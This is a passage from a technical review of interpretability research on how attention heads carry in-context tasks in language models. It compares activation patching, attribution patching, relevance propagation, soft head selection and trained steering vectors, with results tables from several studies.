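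Task vectors taken from the whole residual stream can transfer from text to images. Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024), in *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, recorded the stream on text examples, such as countries and their capitals, and inserted it while a model processed a picture. Over six tasks, Idefics2 was right 51% of the time, compared with 43% when the prompt contained image examples. As with Hendel and colleagues' task vectors, this doesn't show what the function-vector heads contribute. The model also had to generate a word in both cases, whereas the clearest failures of transfer so far come from switching between generating an answer and choosing one from a list.

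### Comparing the heads with human brain activity

*Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, by an overlapping team, tested how much models depend on each kind of head. The models had to complete patterns such as AAABAAA → B, with words in place of the letters, after three solved examples. The experimenters ranked every head by AIE (estimated from gradients), by concept score, and by similarity to human brain activity.

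The human data came from an earlier experiment that recruited 25 adults, who completed similar patterns of icons while researchers recorded their eye movements and brain electrical activity. For each of eight patterns, the experimenters averaged the signal from 17 electrodes at the front of the head over the 600 milliseconds after each glance at an icon. Comparing the eight averages in pairs gives 28 dissimilarities. An attention head's brain score is the rank correlation between these 28 dissimilarities and the 28 for its own outputs. This method, called representational similarity analysis, can compare a brain with an attention head even though they have no units in common.

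In 17 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, the experimenters then removed heads in the order of each ranking by setting their outputs to zero. The table shows how much further accuracy fell than when they removed the same number of randomly chosen heads.

| Ranking | Largest extra loss, average over models | Share of heads removed at that point | Models hurt more than by random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
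| AIE | 42.6 points | 12.5% | 17 of 17 |
| Concept score | 20.7 points | 19.5% | 17 of 17 |
| Brain score | 12.8 points | 24.5% | 15 of 17 |

Removing the 125 heads with the highest AIE, out of 5,120 in Llama 3.1 70B, cut accuracy from 71.5% to below the 25% expected from guessing among the four options.

These results are better evidence than the weak multiple-choice patching results that causal heads work across formats. In the 17-model comparison, the experimenters ranked heads by AIE on open-ended prompts but measured the damage on multiple-choice prompts, so the ranking found heads that the models need in a format that wasn't used to rank them. However, the answer already appears in the pattern in both formats, so the comparison doesn't test whether the same heads work both for extracting an answer and for generating one.

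Brain scores were almost uncorrelated with AIE, averaging 0.017 across models. Their correlation with concept scores averaged 0.10 and ranged from −0.20 to 0.33. Noise may partly explain these weak correlations. Even if the 28 comparisons were independent, a head with no real similarity to the brain data would typically score about 0.19 above or below zero by chance.

"Novelty heads" attend to the symbol that appears only once in a pattern. In all 17 models, their attention shifted between patterns in much the same way as people's gaze, but removing them did less damage than removing random heads. Function-vector heads attended to the same symbol in the five patterns where it was also the answer, so where a head attends doesn't show whether the model uses its output.

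### Detection and execution, or a backup

Opiełka and colleagues suggest two explanations for why a model would have both kinds of head. Concept heads may detect the task, and function-vector heads then carry it out. Alternatively, the two kinds may work independently, with concept heads serving as backups, like the heads that compensate for missing name movers in GPT-2 small.

Other work has found separate stages of detection and execution, though not in these heads. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) breaks a model's activations into features, directions that each tend to represent one thing. It found task-detection features that work best at layer 11 and task-execution features that work best at layer 12. Ablating the detection features substantially reduced the activity of the execution features. Yang, Li and colleagues found a similar relationship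 between heads. When they scaled up the heads whose outputs resemble words for the task, more of the heads that retrieve answers had the right answer among their top words. The task-word heads were mostly different from the top 20 function-vector heads, but it isn't known whether they are the same as the concept heads.

The model's errors also fit this explanation. In Opiełka and colleagues' 2025 study, concept vectors sometimes grouped a prompt with the right relation even when the model gave the wrong answer, as we would expect if the model had detected the task but failed to carry it out.

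The main difficulty is that concept vectors rarely make the model start a task. If detecting "antonym" were enough to trigger the function-vector heads, adding the antonym concept vector to a bare query should produce antonyms. The function-vector heads may also need information about the format, which concept vectors mostly leave out. The two signals would then form an AND gate, which patching one head at a time tends to miss.

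Opiełka and colleagues point out that both kinds of head lie in similar layers, which could mean that they work in parallel. One kind could also feed into the other, since in Llama 3.1 70B the two most consistent function-vector heads are in layers 31 and 35, while the 150 heads with the highest concept scores on the pattern task are spread over layers 22 to 39.

If concept heads were a backup, that would explain their low AIEs, but removing them shouldn't hurt a model whose main heads are intact. Yet removing heads by concept score hurt all 17 models more than random removal did. This result isn't decisive, because removing a fifth of a model's heads also removes about a fifth of its function-vector heads by chance, and probably more, given how much the longer lists overlap.

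A cleaner test would remove only the concept heads with a low AIE and record what the function-vector heads output. If the function-vector heads rely on concept heads to detect the task, their outputs should lose task information. If concept heads are a backup, those outputs should stay much the same, and removing the concept heads should hurt performance more once some of the function-vector heads have been removed.

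## Gradient-based and learned alternatives to patching every head

Mean-activation patching requires a separate run for every head on every corrupted prompt, which came to 201,600 runs for GPT-J. Gradient methods replace these runs with one backward pass per prompt. Learned methods don't rank heads one by one, but train weights, or a whole vector, until the model gives the right answers. Both kinds of method can produce vectors that trigger tasks more reliably than vectors built from heads ranked by AIE, but they provide less information about what the model itself does with a prompt.

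### The first-order estimate

As before, $g(a)$ is the right answer's probability on one corrupted prompt when a head's output is $a$. The head's output on that prompt is $\tilde a$ and its clean mean is $\bar a$, so its CIE is $g(\bar a) - g(\tilde a)$. If $g$ were a straight line, its slope at $\tilde a$ would be enough to work out the difference:

$$g(\bar a) - g(\tilde a) \approx \nabla g(\tilde a) \cdot (\bar a - \tilde a)$$

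The gradient $\nabla g(\tilde a)$ has one slope for each number in the head's output. The estimate is the sum of these slopes, each multiplied by how much the patch would change the corresponding number.

Nanda's *Attribution Patching* introduced this as a fast substitute for activation patching. One backward pass, the computation that training uses to adjust a model's weights, yields the gradients for all heads at once. It takes about as much computation as two ordinary runs, in addition to the forward run that precedes it. For GPT-J's 450 corrupted prompts, the estimates would therefore take about as much computation as 1,350 runs, roughly 150 times less than full patching. Both methods also need the runs that produce the clean means. The saving grows with the number of places to patch. For every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, Nanda estimates a saving of about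 30,000-fold.

The linear estimate affects the ranking of heads in two ways. First, its value for the mean clean output equals the average of its values for the individual clean outputs, so it can't distinguish patching the mean from averaging single patches. Second, it gives little weight to corrupted prompts that leave the right answer with a low probability, because the gradient of a probability $p$ equals $p$ times the gradient of $\log p$. If the slope in log-probability is the same, a prompt that leaves the right answer at 0.001 gets a hundredth of the weight of one that leaves it at 0.1. Full patching can still detect a large jump from 0.001, which the linear estimate mostly misses.

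### When the estimate fails

Suppose the probability of the right answer is $1/(1+e^{-z})$, an S-shaped function of a single score $z$, and patching a head raises $z$ by a fixed amount.

| Probability before the patch | Rise in $z$ | First-order estimate | True effect | Reliability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.2 | 0.048 | 0.049 | 0.02 |
| 0.0025 | 6 | 0.015 | 0.498 | 3.0 |
| 0.50 | 6 | 1.500 | 0.498 | 0 |

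The first estimate is almost exact because the patch is small. In the second row, the curve is saturated and nearly flat at the starting point, so the estimate misses almost all of a very large effect. It would rank this head below the one in the first row. In the third row, the curve starts steep and then flattens, so the estimate comes to an impossible 150 percentage points.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, propose a warning sign based on the next term of the expansion. With $\delta = \bar a - \tilde a$ and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of $g$ at $\tilde a$, their reliability score is

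$$R = \frac{|\delta^\top H \delta|}{2\,|\nabla g(\tilde a) \cdot \delta|}$$

The score compares the first term that the estimate leaves out with the estimate itself. A score near 0 suggests the estimate is sound, and a score near 1 or above means curvature could change the estimate's size or even its sign. Calculating the score takes about three times as long as a single backward pass.

In the toy case, the score flags the error in the second row but not the third, because the S-curve has no curvature at its midpoint. The score omits a further term in Zhang and Wang's error bounds that covers such cases. Their fuller correction splits the patch into small steps and recalculates the slope and curvature at each one. With five steps, the estimates in the last two rows become 0.488 and 0.508, both close to the true 0.498. In Llama 3.1 8B, the five-step version reduced the error by up to 82%.

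Most of the error comes from how later layers respond to the patch. In three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the curvature at the patched neuron itself, and the two were almost uncorrelated (correlation 0.04). Correcting with the neuron's own curvature produced errors of more than 750%, worse than no correction.

*AtP* (2024) identifies two situations in which the estimate misses important components. One is saturated attention. When a head gives nearly all of its attention to one token, a small change in its attention scores has almost no effect, so the slope is close to zero, even though a larger change could redirect the head entirely. The fix is to recompute the attention exactly and use gradients only for the steps after it. This works when an experimenter patches the vectors that determine where a head attends. When the experimenter patches a head's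 output instead, the slope can still miss changes in where later heads attend.

The other situation is cancellation, where a head raises the answer's score by one route and lowers it by another. Suppose the slopes predict effects of +1.0 and −1.0, so the estimate is zero. If the second route saturates and contributes only −0.4, the true effect is +0.6. *AtP* deals with this by randomly switching off parts of the backward pass, so that the two routes don't always cancel. It also suggests setting aside the components with high estimates and patching random groups of the others to bound how large any missed effect could be.

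For head outputs, the estimate is usually good enough to be useful. On the name-completion task in GPT-2 small, Nanda found that it matched activation patching well for heads but badly for the whole residual stream, where a patch changes much more at once. Backup heads were an exception, because their responses to a full patch mostly cancel out but the slope at the starting point is steep. The estimate therefore marks them as important when patching doesn't. Nanda considers this an advantage for an exploratory method, since an experimenter would want to know about those heads.

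The closest test for mean-activation patching is in *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, which compared the estimates with full patching for all 5,120 heads in Llama 3.1 70B. The effect sizes correlated at 0.983, and the two methods shared 95% of their top 20 heads and about 90% of their top 50 and top 150. But the rank correlation over all heads was only 0.60. A few large effects dominate the 0.983 correlation, while most heads have effects near zero, where small errors easily change their order.

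This test covers one model and one pattern-completion task, but it supports Nanda's recommendation to patch only the heads with the highest estimates. In GPT-J, exact patching of the top 50 heads would take 22,500 runs, about a ninth of the number needed to patch every head. The final scores would then come from real interventions, and the method would miss only heads whose estimates were too low to make the top 50.

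### Tracing relevance back to the instruction

Layer-wise relevance propagation also uses a single backward pass, but it measures how much each value contributed to the model's score for the right answer. It divides that score backwards, layer by layer, among the values that produced it, without replacing any activations.

Multiplying each input by its gradient can give contributions that don't add up to the score. If a layer multiplies 2 by 3 to get 6, the contributions are 2 × 3 and 3 × 2, which total 12, twice the output. Relevance propagation halves the gradients at such products, so each input contributes 3 and the total is 6. Similar rules treat the scaling factors in normalisation layers as constants.

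Pham, Segeler and colleagues (2026), in *Fast & Faithful Function Vectors*, used this method to select heads for tasks given as written instructions. They first marked the words that define the task, such as "country" in "Predict the country of the capital city". They found these words by hand, deleting others until any further deletion would leave the task undefined. A head's score is then

$$\rho^h = \sum_{j \in J} \max\big(R(A^h_{S,j} \mid y),\ 0\big)$$

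where $J$ is the set of marked words, $A^h_{S,j}$ is the attention that head $h$ pays from the last token to word $j$, and $R(\cdot \mid y)$ is that attention weight's share of the score for the right answer $y$. A head ranks high if it reads the task-defining words *and* this reading contributes to the answer. A head that picks up the task from some other token, after earlier layers have moved the information there, could score zero.

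Pham and colleagues compared this ranking with the AIE ranking in instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B, on 47 tasks. They used five instructions per task, and for the AIE they replaced each instruction with random tokens of about the same probability. They kept the top 20 heads from each ranking and tested those heads' mean outputs on queries with no instruction.

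| Model | Samples per minute, AIE | Samples per minute, relevance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.6 | 1,542 | 337 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6 | 1,308 | 803 |
| Qwen3 4B | 3.0 | 1,168 | 394 |

On average, relevance propagation was about 500 times faster than patching. Some of this speedup probably comes from differences in implementation. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, so replacing 1,024 runs with one forward and one backward pass should be about 340 times faster, but the reported speedup was 803. The comparison didn't include the first-order estimate, which would be similarly fast.

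With one set of heads for all tasks, the relevance heads gave higher accuracy than the AIE heads in every model, by up to 19.4 percentage points. Capitalisation and translation worked to a meaningful degree only with the relevance heads. But with heads chosen separately for each task, the two rankings did about equally well.

The AIE can find useful heads for each task, and much of its disadvantage comes from averaging its scores over tasks. This may be because tasks with large changes in probability count for more in the average. The comparison leaves out the first-order estimate, so it is hard to know whether the relevance heads did better because of the propagation rules or because the score concentrates on task-defining words.

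Accuracy also understates how well the vectors worked. Of 41 wrong answers on antonyms, 17 were synonyms of the expected word, such as "bad" instead of "evil", and 9 were prefixes such as "non" that could have begun a correct answer. Counting these 26 as correct would raise accuracy to 96%.

### Two different sets that both work

The heads selected by the two rankings were mostly different, and the heads they shared were all in the middle layers. Two such sets could work about equally well for several reasons.

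The model may carry the task information redundantly, so that either set of heads supplies enough of it. Or the shared heads may produce most of the effect, with the rest of each set adding little. The test may also be easy to pass, because a bare query doesn't specify the task, and many different changes to the residual stream might be enough to determine it.

Removing heads while the model follows a real instruction would help tell these apart. If the task is redundant, removing either set should do little damage and removing both should do a lot. If the model relies on the shared heads, removing them alone should do almost as much damage as removing either full set. Pham and colleagues only inserted heads' outputs, so their results don't show which of the three is correct.

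The result does weaken one argument that models use different mechanisms for examples and instructions, which is that Davidson and colleagues' two lists of heads overlap little. Here two rankings barely overlap even on the same kind of prompt, so low overlap between lists of 20 heads is weak evidence of different mechanisms unless each list also proves necessary for its own kind of prompt.

### One layer or many

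Pham and colleagues also tested a "distributed function vector", which inserts each head's mean output at the layer and head it came from instead of adding the summed means at one layer. This removes the need to search for the best layer, and it improved accuracy in every model with both sets of heads, by up to 15.6 percentage points.

This seems to conflict with the earlier test in GPT-J, where Todd and colleagues found little difference between the two methods. The conflict could come from how widely the selected heads are spread across layers. Most of GPT-J's top ten are in the early-middle layers, and when heads are that close together, adding their sum at one nearby layer makes little difference. If the heads are spread through the network, some outputs are added many layers too early, and the layers in between may alter them. The studies also used different models and differed in whether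 the prompts contained examples or instructions, so a better comparison would run both methods on both kinds of prompt in a single model.

Distributed insertion is closer to what happens in a normal run, so it's the better test of whether a set of heads is sufficient. But it's less convenient than a single vector, because one can't decode 20 outputs at different layers into a list of words, or add and subtract them, as easily as one can with function vectors.

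### Learning a weight for every head

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Head Selection for Injecting ICL-Derived Task Embeddings*, avoid choosing a cutoff by giving every head a weight between 0 and 1. For each task, they average every head's last-token output over 50 prompts with ten examples each. Then they run the model on queries without examples and replace each head's output $o$ at the last token with a mixture of $o$ and its mean $t$:

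$$o \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,o + \alpha\,t$$

All the weights $\alpha$ start at 0.5. Over 400 training steps, gradient descent adjusts them to make the right answers more likely, while the model and the means stay fixed.

Training the weights together can find heads that one-by-one patching misses. Heads D and E from the earlier example raise the answer's probability by 0.12 when patched together, but neither has any effect alone. Suppose their joint effect is $0.12\,\alpha_D\,\alpha_E$. Patching only D leaves $\alpha_E$ at 0, so the measured effect and the first-order estimate are both zero. But if both weights start at 0.5, the slope for each is 0.06, so training raises both.

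The table shows average accuracy on Todd and colleagues' 57 tasks in Llama 3.1 8B.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Query alone | 9.9% |
| Function vector | 33.2% |
| Task vector from the residual stream | 59.1% |
| Ten examples in the prompt | 76.8% |
| Soft head selection | 90.0% |

The function vector's score is probably lower than it could be, because Park and colleagues reused the settings for Llama 2 7B without searching for better ones. Still, soft head selection also did better than ten examples, by an average of between 10.2 and 14.3 points in 12 models from four families. Its accuracy stayed between 89.0% and 91.2% with five prompt templates. The method therefore works with each template, though the same heads may not get high weights in all five.

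It is also faster than computing the AIE. Preparing the method and answering 1,000 news-classification prompts took 22 minutes, compared with 270 minutes for function vectors, which required patching every head first.

The trained weights end up close to 0 or 1, so one can treat them as a selection of heads. Fully patching only the heads with weights above 0.5 gave 88.9% accuracy, while patching only the others gave 3.7%, less than with no patch. But the selection contains about half of the model's heads, or roughly 500, so it doesn't identify a small group that carries the task. Nothing in the training discourages high weights, and adding a penalty for them might produce a smaller selection.

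In a control experiment, Park and colleagues replaced every head's mean with a random vector and trained only the weights. Accuracy was 82.9%, higher than with ten real examples. The random vectors held no information about any task, so the task information must have come from the training answers used to fit the 1,024 weights. Using the heads' real means raised accuracy by only seven points. A high weight may therefore indicate that a head's mean carries task information, that it happens to push the model in a useful direction, or that the head's usual output on a bare query interferes and is best overwritten.

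The same problem affects Park and colleagues' evidence for task-specific heads. They inserted the means for one task only into the heads chosen for another. When the task was to pick the one adjective out of five words, heads chosen for the three-word version gave 96.7%, but heads chosen for picking the *verb* gave less than 5%. For translation into French, heads chosen for German or Spanish worked almost as well as those chosen for French. They conclude that heads have strongly task-specific roles. But if the pattern of weights can encode a task by itself, related tasks would share patterns and opposite tasks would have conflicting ones, even if the heads had no such roles in normal use.

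Restricting the method to part of the network supports the same conclusion. Using only the first third of the layers gave 81.5%, only the middle third 84.9%, and only the last third 44.4%. The first and middle thirds share no heads, yet either is enough for most tasks. One can therefore steer the model from a much wider range of layers than the middle ones, where the heads with the highest AIE are.

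*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* ranks heads by comparing each head's mean output on a task with its mean output on general text. This takes even less compute because it uses neither gradients nor answers. The vector is then the sum of the differences instead of the sum of the means. This ranking can't overfit to the answers, but a head's output may change a lot between tasks without affecting what the model predicts.

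### Training the vector itself

Yang, Cho and colleagues do away with the heads' outputs altogether. They add a vector $\theta$ to the residual stream and train it by gradient descent to make the right answers to bare queries more likely. The vector never comes from a prompt with examples. These are the average accuracies in Llama 3.1 8B on seven tasks, three of them from Todd and colleagues and four of them text classification, with each vector inserted at the middle layer:

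| Where the vector goes | Function vector | Trained vector |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | 37.3% | 83.5% |
| Fourth token | 2.7% | 78.4% |
| Last token of a prompt with eight examples | 74.8% | 84.6% |

The large gap at the last token shows that inserting a single vector at one layer can be enough to trigger these tasks. So when a function vector fails on one of them, the sum of the heads' mean activations either lacks something or has the wrong form for that layer.

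Function vectors stop working in late layers, but vectors trained for those layers keep a useful amount of accuracy, so late layers can still respond to task information if it arrives in the right form. Yang, Cho and colleagues found that the late trained vectors decode into words related to the task, while the early ones decode into apparently random words. The layers after an early vector rotate it towards the answer words in a nearly linear way. A late vector has to point towards those words already, which may be why the heads' mean outputs, taken mostly from the middle of the network, don't work in late layers.

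They also looked at the heads that read the vector, not just the function-vector heads that would normally write it. Most of these readers are just after the insertion layer, with a second group in the final layers. Removing the 10% of later heads that most influenced the answer hurt accuracy far more than removing a random 10%. The AIE doesn't distinguish writers from readers, so this result helps explain what happens after a function vector enters the residual stream.

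However, a trained vector may contain less information about the task than its accuracy suggests. A vector trained on SNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, scored 46.2% on a similar dataset, RTE, and at most 1.3% on five other tasks. Both datasets use the labels "true" and "false", and guessing between them would be right about half the time. The vector therefore seems to have transferred little beyond the choice of labels, although Yang, Cho and colleagues describe the RTE result as non-trivial.

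The main drawback of training a vector is that it only has to make the model give the right answers, and a vector of 4,096 numbers could do that in a way that no prompt does. Yang, Cho and colleagues found that, on film reviews, trained vectors moved the residual stream in the same direction as real examples do, by three measures. But all three measures track the labels "positive" and "negative", so any vector that produced the right labels would have to change them. A stronger test would remove the heads that read the trained vector while the model works from real examples. If accuracy fell as much as it does when those heads are removed with the trained vector in place, the vector and the examples would probably share a route through the later layers.
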